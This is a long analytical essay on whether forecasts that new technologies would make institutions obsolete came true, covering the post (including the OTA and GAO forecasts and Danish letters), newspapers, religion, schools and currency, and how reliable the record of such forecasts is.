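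Most viewers of religious television were already believers and churchgoers. When asked whether the programmes had changed their involvement in their local church, 7% said it had increased and 3% said it had decreased. Viewers attended church about as often as equally religious non-viewers, except in some small groups, including divorced people and those who needed help to get about. About 14% of viewers called the programmes a substitute for going to church, but some of them were too old or ill to go anyway.

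The programmes are also hard to reconcile with Bultmann's sentence, because they used electrical technology to show people claiming miracles. About 5% of the people who appeared on them claimed to have been healed during or after a broadcast.

Ordinary television looked more harmful to churches than religious television did. According to Christianity Today's *Study Finds Little Evidence That Religious TV Hurts Local*, people who watched more network television were less likely to attend services or read the Bible. George Gerbner, dean of the Annenberg School, thought television had begun to meet needs that religion used to meet. He may have been right, but people who don't go to church also have more time to watch television. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and *A Critical Review of the Religion and Television Research Report* judged the study's methods inadequate for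 its questions.

Better evidence that competing activities can reduce churchgoing comes from the repeal of American laws against Sunday trading. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that church attendance and donations fell when states repealed these laws. Because states did so at different times, a general national trend cannot easily explain the result. Shops are not a new technology, but television could plausibly compete for people's time in the same way.

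The pandemic tested remote worship on a much larger scale in 2020, when most American congregations moved their services online. About a third of American adults attended in person at least once a month in both 2019 and 2023–24. Roughly a quarter now regularly watch services online or on television, and many of them also attend in person.

### The internet and religious affiliation

The internet might weaken religion by showing people other beliefs and connecting them with other doubters. In *Religious Affiliation, Education and Internet Use*, the computer scientist Allen Downey (2014) looked for such an effect in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. After allowing for factors such as education and religious upbringing, he found that people who used the internet for at least seven hours a week had 0.58 times the odds of belonging to a religion.

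An odds ratio of 0.58 can correspond to a fairly small difference in religious affiliation. If 90% of people who don't use the internet belong to a religion, their odds of belonging are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.58 gives internet users odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%, so 16% of them have no religion, compared with 10% of non-users. Downey calculated that internet use could account for about 20% of the fall in American affiliation between the 1980s and 2010.

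That figure holds only if internet use caused the difference. Curious or unconventional people may have gone online sooner and been more willing to leave their church, and researchers can adjust only for traits the survey measured. The timing in America fits a causal role, since disaffiliation there sped up in the 1990s as the internet spread. But much of Europe's decline came earlier, so the internet can't have started it there.

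*Tinkering with Technology and Religion in the Digital Age* (2017), by the sociologist Paul McClure, found a similar pattern in another American survey. People who used the internet more were more likely to have no religion and less likely to think that only one religion is true, but they did not attend services less often after controlling for other differences. People who watched more television did attend less. Television may take up people's time while the internet changes their views, although these data are also correlational.

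### Robots, AI and belief

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines*, proposed a mechanism much like Wallace's, in which people turn to gods for help with problems beyond human ability and may feel less need of them once machines seem to solve such problems. Using four datasets covering more than three million people, they found that religion had declined more in countries and American metropolitan areas with greater exposure to robots, and among individuals whose work was more exposed to AI. The main results held after they controlled for wealth, access to electricity and the spread of telecommunications.

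The researchers also ran an experiment in which people who read about advances in AI reported weaker religious conviction than people who read about other scientific advances. This is the only part of the work that can directly show cause and effect, but it measured what people said just after reading, and the effect may fade within days.

The study is more ambitious than Downey's, and it follows places and people over time, which is better than comparing them once. But most industrial robots work in car and electronics factories, where few people see them, so it is hard to believe that they changed many minds about God by looking powerful. Places that install robots may also be losing factory jobs, attracting graduates or changing in other ways that weaken churches. In some countries, churches were emptying before factories had any robots, so robots can't explain the decline there. The researchers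 claim only that automation explains part of the recent decline.

Pew found that American religious affiliation, prayer and attendance were all roughly stable between 2020 and 2025, after many years of decline. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 fell within this period and let hundreds of millions of people in the United States talk to a capable machine. If seeing such machines quickly weakened faith, the effect should have begun to show there, so the stability is rough further evidence against that idea.

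## Which forecasts came true?

Forecasters have had the most success with institutions that deliver information on paper. The letter post, printed newspapers and telephone directories have all shrunk greatly, as predicted, and the internet was a major cause. But forecasters who gave dates mostly expected the decline too early, and even in the clearest cases part of the institution has survived.

### Two forecasts for the American post office

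By the late 1970s, members of Congress worried that computers would take business from the US Postal Service, and they asked two of their own agencies what might happen. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, replied first, with *Implications Of Electronic Mail For The Postal Service's Work Force* (1981). To estimate how much mail would be lost, GAO staff averaged the figures in earlier studies, because they saw no reason to trust one more than another. They projected that by 2000 electronic mail would take 12.3 billion first-class items a year, and that other systems, such as electronic payments, would take another 16 billion.

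The Postal Service used 673,000 work-years of labour in 1979 (a work-year is one person working full time for a year). GAO projected that it would need 210,000 fewer by 2000 if private companies offered electronic mail and the Postal Service did not. If the Postal Service ran all electronic mail itself, it would still need 203,000 fewer, because the new systems would employ only about 7,000 people. GAO expected a fall of 88,000 even if electronic communication stopped growing, because it assumed that productivity would rise by 3% a year. The Postmaster General called the projections "guesstimates".

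The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology, followed with a more detailed forecast, *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982). OTA sorted the 93.3 billion items posted in 1977 by content, sender and recipient, with bills from firms to households as one group, and estimated the largest share of each group that could ever go electronically. It chose 90% for bills and 100% for cheques, but only 30% for advertisements sent to a home television screen. Altogether, OTA thought about two-thirds of the mail was vulnerable.

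They then assumed that each group would move along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the limit:

share moved by year t = P / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P is the largest possible share, k is roughly the growth rate at the start, and m is the year when half of P has moved. For electronic payment of bills, OTA assumed the change would be 5% complete in 1985 and 75% complete in 2005. That makes k about 20% a year and m about 2000, when 45% of bills would no longer go through the post. Christensen and his co-authors later used the same kind of curve to forecast the growth of online courses.

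OTA assumed that without electronic competition, mail volume would grow by 2% a year, its average rate since 1900, and then subtracted the mail that would move to electronic systems. It still counted as mail any message sent electronically but printed near its destination and delivered by a letter carrier.

The base case projected that volume would rise to 118 billion items in 1990 and fall to 89 billion in 2000. The report's *Summary* gives a range of 70 to 110 billion for 2000 "under any plausible scenario". OTA also expected volume to peak within ten years and drop below its 1981 level in the 1990s, and staff numbers to be 20–25% lower in 2000 than in 1980. OTA said the study was not a prediction, but it told Congress that these changes were likely by certain dates, so it is fair to grade them.

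### How late the decline came

The table compares the forecasts with official figures. Total mail volumes come from USPS's *Pieces of Mail Handled, Number of Post Offices, Income, and Expenses* (2026). Volumes of first-class mail, which is mostly letters, bills and payments, come from USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926*. Staff numbers come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Postal Service* (2008).

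| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Year of peak volume (OTA) | By 1992 | 2006, at 213.1 billion items |
| Volume below the 1981 level of 110.1 billion (OTA) | In the 1990s | 2025, at 108.7 billion |
| Volume in 2000 (OTA) | 70–110 billion | 207.9 billion |
| First-class volume in 2000 (OTA base case) | 44.9 billion | 103.5 billion |
| Staff in 2000 (OTA) | 20–25% below 1980 | 35% above 1980 |
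| Work-years in 2000 if electronic mail developed (GAO) | About 30% below 1979 | No matching figure, but staff numbers rose |

Mail volume peaked 14 years after OTA's deadline, and the actual volume in 2000 was 2.3 times OTA's base case. OTA had varied its assumptions one at a time to see how much the result changed, for example by delaying all-electronic mail by three years. The highest volume this produced for 2000 was 111 billion pieces.

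The slow arrival of email explains only part of this error. Even if OTA had assumed that nothing would move from paper to computers, its forecast for 2000 would have been too low. With 2% annual growth, and the 10% that OTA added to match recent data, it would have been 93.3 × 1.02²³ × 1.1, or about 162 billion items. Growth of 3%, which OTA considered somewhat optimistic, gives about 203 billion. Americans actually posted 208 billion.

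Computers created mail as well as replacing it, because firms used them to build mailing lists and to print and sort letters cheaply. Between 1980 and 2000, bulk mail, most of it advertising, tripled from 30 billion items to 90 billion, and first-class mail grew by 72%.

The staffing forecasts failed for the same reason. OTA expected the number of items per worker to rise by 1.5% a year, and it rose by about 1.9%, from 159,000 in 1980 to 231,000 in 2000. At the mail volumes OTA forecast, that would have meant far fewer jobs. But the Postal Service had 901,000 employees in 2000, compared with the 500,000 to 534,000 that OTA's percentages imply.

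Postal Service staff numbers did eventually fall, from a peak of 905,766 in 1999 to 617,877 in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Workforce Size and Employment Categories, FY1995-FY2014*. They have since fallen only a little further, to 597,200 in November 2026, about 10% below the 1980 level, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, U.S. Postal Service*. Mail volume has dropped into the range OTA gave for 2000, but without the staff cuts OTA expected. Carriers now have many more addresses to visit, and a parcel takes more work than a letter.

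GAO thought the Postal Service could shrink through retirements and ordinary departures, without major layoffs, and this forecast largely came true, although the Postmaster General had reservations at the time. Between 2007 and 2014 the workforce fell by 168,052. Managers relied on attrition and paid tens of thousands of employees to leave early. The only layoffs that CRS describes affected 249 postmasters in January 2015.

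OTA was right about why mail volume would fall and which mail would decline first. First-class mail peaked in 2001, five years before total mail volume. In a paper, the Postal Service's inspector general named the switch to electronic alternatives as the main reason volume has fallen since 2006. First-class mail did not drop to the level OTA's base case predicted for 2000 until 2024, when Americans sent 44.4 billion items, so on this measure the forecast was about 24 years early.

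Cheques also declined later than forecast, though the delay was shorter. OTA assumed that by 2005 electronic payment would replace three-quarters of the cheques people sent by post. Americans wrote about 50 billion cheques in 1995 and about 11 billion in 2021, so total cheque use had fallen by three-quarters about fifteen years after OTA's date.

This report grades the American letter post as "persisted" at the dates the Office of Technology Assessment gave, and as "reduced" now, with about half of its peak volume. The delay matters to anyone who had to act on the forecast. For example, a 30-year-old who turned down a postal job in 1982 because of the forecast could have worked there until retirement before volume fell below its 1981 level.

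The Postal Service's own forecast from the late 1990s, when the internet was already spreading, was much better. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* reports that the agency expected first-class mail to grow by 1.8% a year until 2002 and then fall by 2.5% a year until 2008. From 100.4 billion items in 1998, those rates give 92.6 billion in 2008 (100.4 × 1.018⁴ × 0.975⁶). The actual figure was 90.7 billion, and the peak came only a year earlier than forecast. This was partly luck, because nearly half of the fall after 2002 came in 2008 alone, as a recession began. Still, it suggests that a decline is easier to forecast ten years ahead than twenty.

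### Letters in Denmark

Some historians doubt that the decline of the post was inevitable. *The Premature Death of Electronic Mail* (Ellis, 2013) describes E-COM, a service that the US Postal Service launched in January 1982. A business sent its letters to the Postal Service by computer, one of 25 post offices printed them, and carriers delivered them within two days. In July 1982 customers were sending about 172,000 messages a week, a rate of 9 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the market for such printed electronic mail could reach 7 to 17 billion messages a year within two decades, but E-COM closed in 1985.

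Ellis blames telecommunications companies, which did not want a public competitor, and regulators, who forced changes to E-COM's design that ensured it would fail. In this account, politics explains the Postal Service's growing obsolescence better than technology does. That is plausible for E-COM but less convincing for letters in general, because E-COM still depended on paper, and customers would probably have left it for email.

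Denmark's postal operator did get into electronic mail. It long owned half of e-Boks, which runs a digital mailbox where Danes receive letters from banks and public authorities. Danish letter volumes still fell by around 90% from 2000, the fastest decline in the world, according to *Denmark's postal reform*, an article from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. By 2023, an estimated 95% of Danes were using digital mail. A successful E-COM might have kept the US Postal Service in a growing business, but it probably would not have prevented the decline in paper letters.

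Danish law used to require the state to designate one company to provide a universal letter service. The state designated PostNord, and by 2023 was paying it an estimated 150 million kroner a year (about $23 million) to cover the cost. A new law removed the requirement from 1 January 2024. Any licensed company may now deliver letters, and one that operates nationwide must offer at least one letter or parcel product at the same price everywhere. PostNord decided to stop delivering letters in Denmark and delivered its last one on 30 December 2025.

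A private company, DAO, delivers letters throughout Denmark, although many people thought letters had ended there when the postal service stopped delivering them. The headline of Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025) is easy to read that way, but the article explains that a private company would take over. DAO already distributed newspapers, magazines and parcels, so it can spread the cost of each round over several products. Peter Hilmer Fuglsang-Damgaard, an official at the Danish transport ministry, told the UPU that the obligation to provide a universal service "was not abolished" and still rests with the state. The state pays for deliveries to blind people and supports services to small islands, and the minister can appoint an operator if the market fails.

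PostNord's letter business is graded as displaced because another company now carries Denmark's letters. The Danish letter service is graded as reduced. Danes sent nearly 1.5 billion letters in the peak year, 196 million in 2020 and around 90 million in 2025, about 6% of the peak. A forecast that the national post office would stop carrying letters would have come true, but not a forecast that Danes would no longer be able to post one.

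### Newspapers

Experts who answered the 2004 Pew and Elon survey gave news organisations and publishing the highest rating for expected change, 8.46 out of 10. Newspapers soon went into one of the steepest declines of any old industry. The United States had about 8,900 newspapers in 2005 and fewer than 5,500 in 2025, according to researchers at Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. Newspaper publishers employed about 365,000 people in 2005 and fewer than 100,000 by 2024. Pew Research Center estimates that their advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022.

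Part of the decline in American newspaper circulation came before the internet. Weekday circulation peaked at about 63 million copies in 1984, when almost nobody was online and many people were already getting their news from television. But publishers' advertising revenue kept rising for another two decades, so a forecaster who looked only at their accounts in 2000 would have seen a healthy industry.

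Several people predicted the end of printed newspapers and gave a date. In June 2008 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, told *The Washington Post* that within ten years there would be no newspapers or magazines on paper. In 2010 the Australian futurist Ross Dawson published a timeline on which newspapers "in their current form" would become insignificant in the United States by 2017. That year American newspapers still had a weekday circulation of about 31 million, including digital copies, and took in about $16 billion from advertising. Both men correctly predicted a decline but were much too confident about its speed, although "insignificant" is vague enough that Dawson could claim to have been right about some towns.

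The internet clearly displaced newspapers as a place to advertise. Classified advertisements went first, to websites such as Craigslist that let people list a flat or a used car for free. Search engines and social networks then took much of the rest, because they could show an advertisement to people likely to want the product. Advertisers still reach customers, often more cheaply, but their money no longer pays for reporters.

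National news has done better. *The New York Times* has more than 12 million subscribers, far more than it ever had in print, and most of them read it only in digital form. Readers can also choose from many websites, newsletters and podcasts.

Nobody has properly replaced newspapers' local reporting. Newspapers had about 71,000 newsroom employees in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, a loss of 40,000. News websites without a print edition added only about 11,000 over the same period, and many of those jobs were in a few big cities. More than 200 American counties now have no local news outlet.

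The loss of local newspapers seems to have made borrowing more expensive for local governments. The finance researchers Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that these governments paid about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their bonds after a newspaper closed, presumably because investors worried that nobody was watching how officials spent the money. The researchers compared the affected counties with similar neighbours, which makes it less likely that existing local problems caused both the closures and the higher interest.

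Printed newspapers and local reporting therefore count as reduced, though local reporting has more or less disappeared in some counties. In that respect newspapers are a worse case than Danish letters, because a Dane can post a letter through DAO, but a resident of a county without reporters may have no practical way to find out what happened at a council meeting.

### Clifford Stoll's scepticism

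In February 1995 *Newsweek* published an article by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, that attacked predictions about the internet. People now quote it mainly to mock it, which is a little unfair. Stoll wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper", that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher and that no computer network would change how government works. He also ridiculed the idea that people would buy books, plane tickets and other things online.

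Stoll was right about teachers and mostly right about government, since people now file their taxes online but still have the same legislatures, courts and ministries. He was wrong about newspapers, as fewer than one in ten American adults now prefers to get news in print. He was also wrong about flights and about books, which Amazon began selling to the public five months after his article appeared.

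Stoll's record on shops is more mixed. He scoffed at two claims, that people would buy things online and that stores would become obsolete. The first came true, but he was closer to the truth than the enthusiasts on the second, because online sales were still only about 16% of American retail sales in 2025.

Stoll's reasons don't explain which of his forecasts succeeded. He thought online shopping would fail because there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, a problem engineers solved within a few years. He also thought it would fail because it had no salespeople. He was right about schools, but his case for teachers similarly rested on the value of human contact. He was sceptical about almost everything, so he was bound to be right wherever little changed, and a reader in 1995 could not have used the article to tell which institutions were in danger.

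By 2010, when his article resurfaced, Stoll was selling handmade glass bottles over the internet. He called the article a howler and said that he now reminded himself that he might be wrong.

### Telephone directories

A smaller forecast, about printed business directories, came roughly true. In May 2007 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told advertisers that people under 50 would almost entirely stop using the Yellow Pages within five years. Gates had a commercial interest, because Microsoft was selling advertising on its own search engine.

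Gates's forecast of "almost entirely" by 2012 was probably a few years too early, but the business collapsed quickly. Two of the largest American directory publishers filed for bankruptcy in 2009, though heavy debts and the recession contributed. The British Yellow Pages, which started in 1966, printed its last edition in January 2019. People still look up plumbers, but that function has moved away from the printed directory, which is reduced in the United States and has disappeared in Britain. Gates may have had an easier task than OTA because he was looking only five years ahead and people could already find a plumber online.

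## Why did most of the institutions survive?

Most of the institutions probably survived because the new technology did only part of their work, and because it was hard for people to leave them unless others left too. No single explanation fits every case, and some explanations that sound convincing for schools or central banks apply just as well to newspapers, which declined. A simpler possible explanation is that the technologies were not good enough.

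### The technology replaced only one function

Film could take over some of a school's teaching, but a family that relied on film alone would still have needed someone to look after the children and a certificate that employers accepted. Cuban lists "providing custodial care" and sorting pupils by achievement among the historical functions of American schools. If extra functions protect an institution, institutions with only one function should collapse soonest. Telephone directories, which did little except list numbers, did collapse quickly.

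School closures during the pandemic give a rough idea of how much parents depend on schools for childcare. NBER's *Pandemic School Closures and Parents' Labor Supply* (2022) summarises two American studies. In one, Kairon Garcia and Benjamin Cowan found that mothers worked 1.3 fewer hours a week when schools closed, and fathers 1.5 fewer. In the other, *Schools, Job Flexibility, and Married Women's Labor Supply*, Hansen, Sabia and Schaller found that married women with school-aged children worked more after schools reopened, but found no measurable effect on unmarried women. This difference is odd if childcare was the reason, because a single mother often has nobody else at home to look after the children.

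*School Closures, Parental Labor Supply, and Time Use* (Atalay, Kobler and Michaels, 2025) suggests that the effect of closures on parents' working hours may be close to zero. Even before the pandemic, parents worked more hours relative to childless adults in areas that later had more in-person teaching. After adjusting for such local differences, the researchers found no detectable effect of closures. They estimated that the largest plausible effect was two to four hours a week, compared with the roughly 30 hours a week a child spends at school.

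Remote teaching did not replace the childcare that schools provide. When schools switched to it, college-educated parents spent about six more hours a week working from home with children in their care. People over 60 without a degree spent up to four more hours a week caring for other people's children. Both estimates come from a small sample. Families evidently could replace the school's childcare for a year, but they did it by relying on grandparents and by working while looking after children, which few would choose permanently. Childcare is probably part of why parents wanted schools back, though a smaller part than people often assume.

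Having several functions doesn't protect an institution if technology replaces the one that pays for the others. Newspapers are the main evidence for this. The internet at first took mostly their advertising, but advertising supplied about four-fifths of American newspapers' revenue in 2005, so publishers also had to cut reporting. State schools, by contrast, get their money from taxes, so a free online algebra course doesn't reduce their budget for supervising lunch.

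### Law or force kept the institution in place

Governments make education compulsory and collect taxes in the national currency. They can also make local firms block foreign websites, as Goldsmith and Wu showed, and write financial rules that favour the central bank, as Goodhart argued. If law keeps an institution going, the institution should last as long as the law does and weaken when the law changes.

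Legal backing explains the survival of states and central banks fairly well, but it doesn't explain some other cases. American law gives the Postal Service a monopoly on ordinary letters, but that didn't protect it from email. In Denmark, letter volumes had collapsed well before the state dropped its duty to designate a letter carrier. England still has an established church, but most of its regular worshippers have gone. Compulsion also can't be the main reason most American children go to school, because every state lets parents teach their children at home and only about 5% of children learn that way.

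Laws seem to protect an institution when they require people to use it, as when Americans must pay their taxes in dollars. They help much less when they only stop rivals from offering the same service.

The laws may have survived because organisations depend on the existing rules and therefore oppose any large change to them, as North argues in *Five Propositions about Institutional Change*. He adds that secure monopolies "simply do not have to improve to survive", which is plausible for school systems because they face few rivals. But the Postal Service was also a secure monopoly, and its customers left for something its monopoly did not cover.

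### Everyone's use depended on everyone else's

A shopkeeper takes dollars because suppliers and staff take them. A shopkeeper who switched to another currency while others kept using dollars would lose out, even if everyone would be better off switching together. This is a good explanation of why Salvadorans ignored bitcoin. North thinks these network effects, and rules that depend on one another, make institutional change "overwhelmingly incremental and path dependent", meaning that earlier choices limit later ones.

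Diplomas may work in a similar way. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. Suppose half of them produce 1 and half produce 2, and that education teaches them nothing useful. An amount y of education costs a less productive person y, in money and effort, but costs a more productive person only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive will skip education, and the more productive will get exactly y*, if

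2 − y* < 1 and 2 − y*/2 > 1, so 1 < y* < 2

The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive, and keeps paying them more. If y* is 1.5, educated workers end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and the others with 1. If no one got an education, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and everyone would be better off. But a productive worker who was the only one to skip education would drop from 1.25 to 1.

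The model may also explain why cheap online courses did not threaten the diploma. If a technology halves the cost of studying for both groups, the same calculation gives a y* between 2 and 4, so productive people have to study twice as much to stand out. The diploma would stop being useful if a technology made it equally easy for everyone to get, because no value of y* could then separate the two groups.

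How much this matters for real schools is uncertain. Huntington-Klein (2018), in *Human Capital vs. Signaling is Empirically Unresolvable*, accepts that education raises pay both by teaching skills and by identifying people who were already able, but argues that no data can show how much each contributes. In one of his examples, a business and economics programme in Colombia cut its required courses, and its graduates then earned less. The graduates may have been worse at their jobs, or they may only have looked worse, because top employers there tested applicants on the material the programme had dropped.

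Network effects did not save the letter post, even though it was one of the largest networks in the world. People could use email without giving up letters, so they could switch one message at a time. A bank or a government could also move millions of people at once, and since 2014 Danish law has required most adults to receive official letters digitally. Governments can do the same with money, as twelve European countries did in 2002 when they replaced their notes and coins with euros within about two months. Network effects therefore protect an institution mainly when people have to choose between the old system and the new one and nobody can move them all together. North's argument is less useful here because he explains why change is usually gradual, and letters also declined gradually.

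### The institution adopted the technology

Schools bought computers, central banks built electronic payment systems, and preachers went on television. An institution that adopts a rival technology might keep people who would otherwise have left.

Sociologists have studied why organisations tend to adopt new things in the same way. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that coercive, mimetic and normative pressures make organisations in a field alike. In a 2023 lecture with the same title, Powell restates that fierce competition makes organisations similar even without these pressures. Where competition is weak, he says, organisations in a well-structured field grow alike if they share regulators, if success is hard to define or predict, or if their staff belong to an organised profession.

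Schools meet all three of Powell's conditions. This may be why they fitted computers into the usual timetable, and why many online colleges copied the terms, credits and degrees of older ones. Cuban similarly attributes teachers' light use of computers more to common beliefs about teaching and the division of children by age than to a lack of money or training. He summarizes those beliefs as "teaching is telling, learning is listening, and knowledge is what is in books".

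Some organisations adopted the new technology and still lost their old business, because the new business brought in less money or needed fewer organisations. Most large American newspapers had websites by the late 1990s, and journalists copy each other a great deal. The Danish postal company owned half of the country's main digital mailbox. DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about why organisations resemble each other, so it doesn't predict whether they will keep their customers. Powell says that it needs "an equivalent theory of de-institutionalization", an account of how institutions break down.

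### Cheaper service raised demand

Technology can make an institution's own product cheaper, so people use more of it. Staff numbers grow if demand rises faster than output per worker. This happened at the US Postal Service between 1980 and 2000, when mail volume nearly doubled while items per worker rose by only about 45%. Cash machines had a similar effect on bank branches for a while.

The Postal Service's later decline shows the limit of this explanation. Computers made advertising mail cheaper to print and sort, but later they also made it cheaper to send bills electronically than by post. Higher demand can delay a decline by decades, but it does not prevent one once people prefer a substitute. The explanation also hardly applies to the other survivors. State schooling was already free to families, and making sermons cheaper to produce does not lead people to attend church more often.

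### Other necessary changes took decades

A technology often becomes useful only after people have changed much of what surrounds it, as David found with factories and electric motors. Before households could pay bills online, they needed a computer, an internet connection and some confidence that the money would arrive. First-class mail fell to the level the Office of Technology Assessment had forecast, but 24 years late. If delay generally explains why institutions survived, the survivors will also decline in time, and their grades are provisional.

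Film has had more than a century to replace the teacher, so delay is a poor explanation for why it hasn't. Sometimes the machines did not last long enough for schools to reorganise around them. Cuban reports that some American districts built schools around television, language laboratories and programmed lessons in the 1960s and 1970s. In less than a decade, administrators found that teachers were not using the equipment, it was obsolete, or nobody could repair it.

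To argue that a forecast was merely early, one has to name the change that is still missing. For schools, the obvious candidates are another source of childcare and another certificate that employers trust. Schools already provide both, so the argument again depends on what schools do besides teaching.

### The technology was not good enough

Schools and central banks may have survived only because the technologies that were supposed to replace them were worse, in which case people will leave them once something better is available. A film cannot answer a pupil's question, and a television broadcast cannot be paused for a class that needs more time. Bitcoin's value changes too much for a shopkeeper to set prices in it. The clearest declines fit this explanation, because the replacements were better. An email is faster than a letter and costs almost nothing to send, online classified advertisements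 were free and easy to search, and people can find a plumber more quickly with a phone than with a directory.

This is probably the best explanation of why film and radio did not replace schools. It is less certain for television, because early studies found that pupils learned about as much from televised lessons as from ordinary ones. But the pupils generally watched in a classroom with an adult present, so the studies are good evidence that television can deliver a lesson, but not that it can run a class. The studies also relied on standardised tests. Cuban notes that teachers regard personal relationships as essential to learning, and if they are right, the tests did not measure an important part of teaching.

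The explanation is less convincing for money and religion. A stablecoin can settle a payment in seconds, but people still state the price in dollars. Medicine cures many illnesses far more reliably than prayer does, but plenty of patients use both.

The explanation that the technology was not good enough can also become true by definition. If a technology has to be good enough at everything an institution does, including providing childcare and issuing certificates, any institution that survives will seem to confirm the explanation. The explanation is testable only if it is about the function the forecaster named, such as teaching.

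Comparing places that have the same technology helps separate this explanation from the others. Danes and Americans have used the same kinds of email for decades, but Danish letter volumes are about 94% below their peak, while American first-class mail had fallen by less than 60% by 2024. The Danish state's switch to digital mail probably explains some of that difference, which can't be due to the quality of email.

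It would also help to know whether families leave schools once a machine can teach their children as well as a teacher. The AI tutor in *StudentBench* matched human tutors, but the trial did not test this. If schools survive only because machines teach badly, many families would probably leave. If most stay, researchers could offer some families free supervised childcare and others a certificate that employers accept, and see which offer persuades more to leave.

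After schools reopened during the pandemic, employment rose by 3.9 percentage points among married mothers of 12- to 17-year-olds and by 2.5 points among those with children aged 6 to 11, according to NBER. Teenagers need less looking after, so if childcare were the only reason, the rise should have been larger among mothers of the younger children. Hansen, Sabia and Schaller think some mothers may have stopped working to make sure that older children kept up their grades. If so, remote teaching was not good enough without a parent's help, which may help explain why schools survived. However, the gap between the two estimates is small and could be due to chance.

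### Could anyone have told the two groups apart?

The table compares two institutions that declined, the letter post and newspapers, with three that have mostly persisted. Churches are a mixed case because they have declined in much of Europe. The entries are rough judgements.

| Factor | Letter post | Newspapers | Schools | Central banks | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions beyond the one replaced | Parcels, some advertising | Reporting, but advertising paid for it | Childcare, certificates | Emergency lending, unit of account | Community, rites, belief |
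| Law or force | Monopoly on letters in the US, but no duty to post any | Little | Education compulsory | Taxes due in national currency | Little in most rich countries |
| Use depends on others' use | Yes, but people could use email too | Mainly for classified advertisements | Strongly, for diplomas | Very strongly | Within a congregation |
| Adopted the technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
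| Cheaper service raised demand | Yes, until 2006 | More online readers, but less revenue | Little | No | No |
| Waiting for other changes | Yes, for about two decades | Yes, for home internet access | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Technology good enough at the main job | Yes, for most messages and bills | Yes for advertising, no for local reporting | Not film or television | Yes for payments, not for stable prices | No clear equivalent |

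Several of these factors would not have helped a forecaster predict which institutions would survive. All five institutions adopted the technology and had more than one function, so neither factor distinguishes between them. Dependence on a network would not have helped either, because the post depended on one, as money does. Rising demand would have been misleading, because the post had the clearest increase and then declined.

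The most useful difference seems to be how easily one person could leave an institution, and whether the institution lost revenue when they did. A household could move a single bill online, which took revenue from the post, and a car seller could move a single advertisement, which took revenue from the newspaper. A parent who takes a child out of school has to arrange care and find another route to a diploma, while still paying the taxes that fund the school. Anyone who abandons the national currency alone faces great inconvenience.

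This rule works less well for churches. In most rich countries people can leave a church whenever they like and take their donations with them, so the rule implies that churches are vulnerable. This is true in much of western Europe, but American churches held up for decades under the same conditions. The rule works even less well for shops. Anyone can move a single purchase online, yet about 84% of American retail sales in 2025 still took place offline.

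Experts did not distinguish in advance between the institutions that would survive and those that would decline. Those surveyed by Pew and Elon in 2004 expected the most change in news organisations, followed by education. One respondent explained that both depend on exchanging information, but a forecaster could not have used that to predict which of them would decline.

All of these factors, including the rule about leaving, come from people who already knew which institutions had declined. With seven factors and only five institutions, at least one pattern is quite likely to fit by luck. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each factor applied to each institution. A given factor would have a 2 in 32 chance of separating the post and newspapers from the other three, since it could apply to either group alone. The chance that at least one of seven factors would do so is 1 − (15/16)⁷, or about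 36%. The rule about leaving combines several factors, so there were even more ways for it to fit by luck. A fair test would apply the rule to institutions whose future is still uncertain and record its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes.

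## How far can the record be trusted?

The record is good enough to show that most well-known obsolescence forecasts had not come true by their stated dates, but not to give a reliable failure rate, because nobody has drawn a random sample of such forecasts. Forecasts survive in books, blogs and newspaper archives because somebody found them striking, and most of the distortions this causes make forecasters look worse than they were.

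### Which forecasts people remember

Probably the most famous failed prediction about technology is a fake. Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, supposedly said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". In his report that year, Duell asked Congress to help improve the patent system, as *Poor Predictions about Technology* points out, and quoted President McKinley on how much the country's progress depended on invention. *Technological Pessimism and Too Good to Check Quotations* (2012) finds the line in an 1899 joke in the comic magazine *Punch*. The quotation is first in Gizmodo's list *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake*.

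People who collect funny mistakes leave out correct forecasts that now sound obvious, which raises the apparent failure rate. For example, anyone who wrote in 1990 that computers would replace the printed encyclopaedia was more or less right, and nobody quotes them. But people also forget dull failures, so a thorough search of old newspapers would turn up more failures as well as more successes.

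Admirers of particular futurists push the rate the other way. Luu found that poor forecasters often pick out a few old predictions that came true, or that sound vaguely like something that did, and use them to promote new ones. For example, some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting bitcoin because he said in an interview that the world would get a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy. Bitcoin uses a lot of energy but otherwise has almost nothing in common with the system he described.

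Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, tried to avoid both kinds of selection. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered them being called the "Big Three". The research firm Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and scored the predictions it found. Among predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

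That is far better than the 3% to 10% that Luu gave professional futurists, and close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. Different people graded the predictions, which may explain part of the gap. The writers also mostly predicted inventions, not their effects on institutions.

### Institutions that no longer exist

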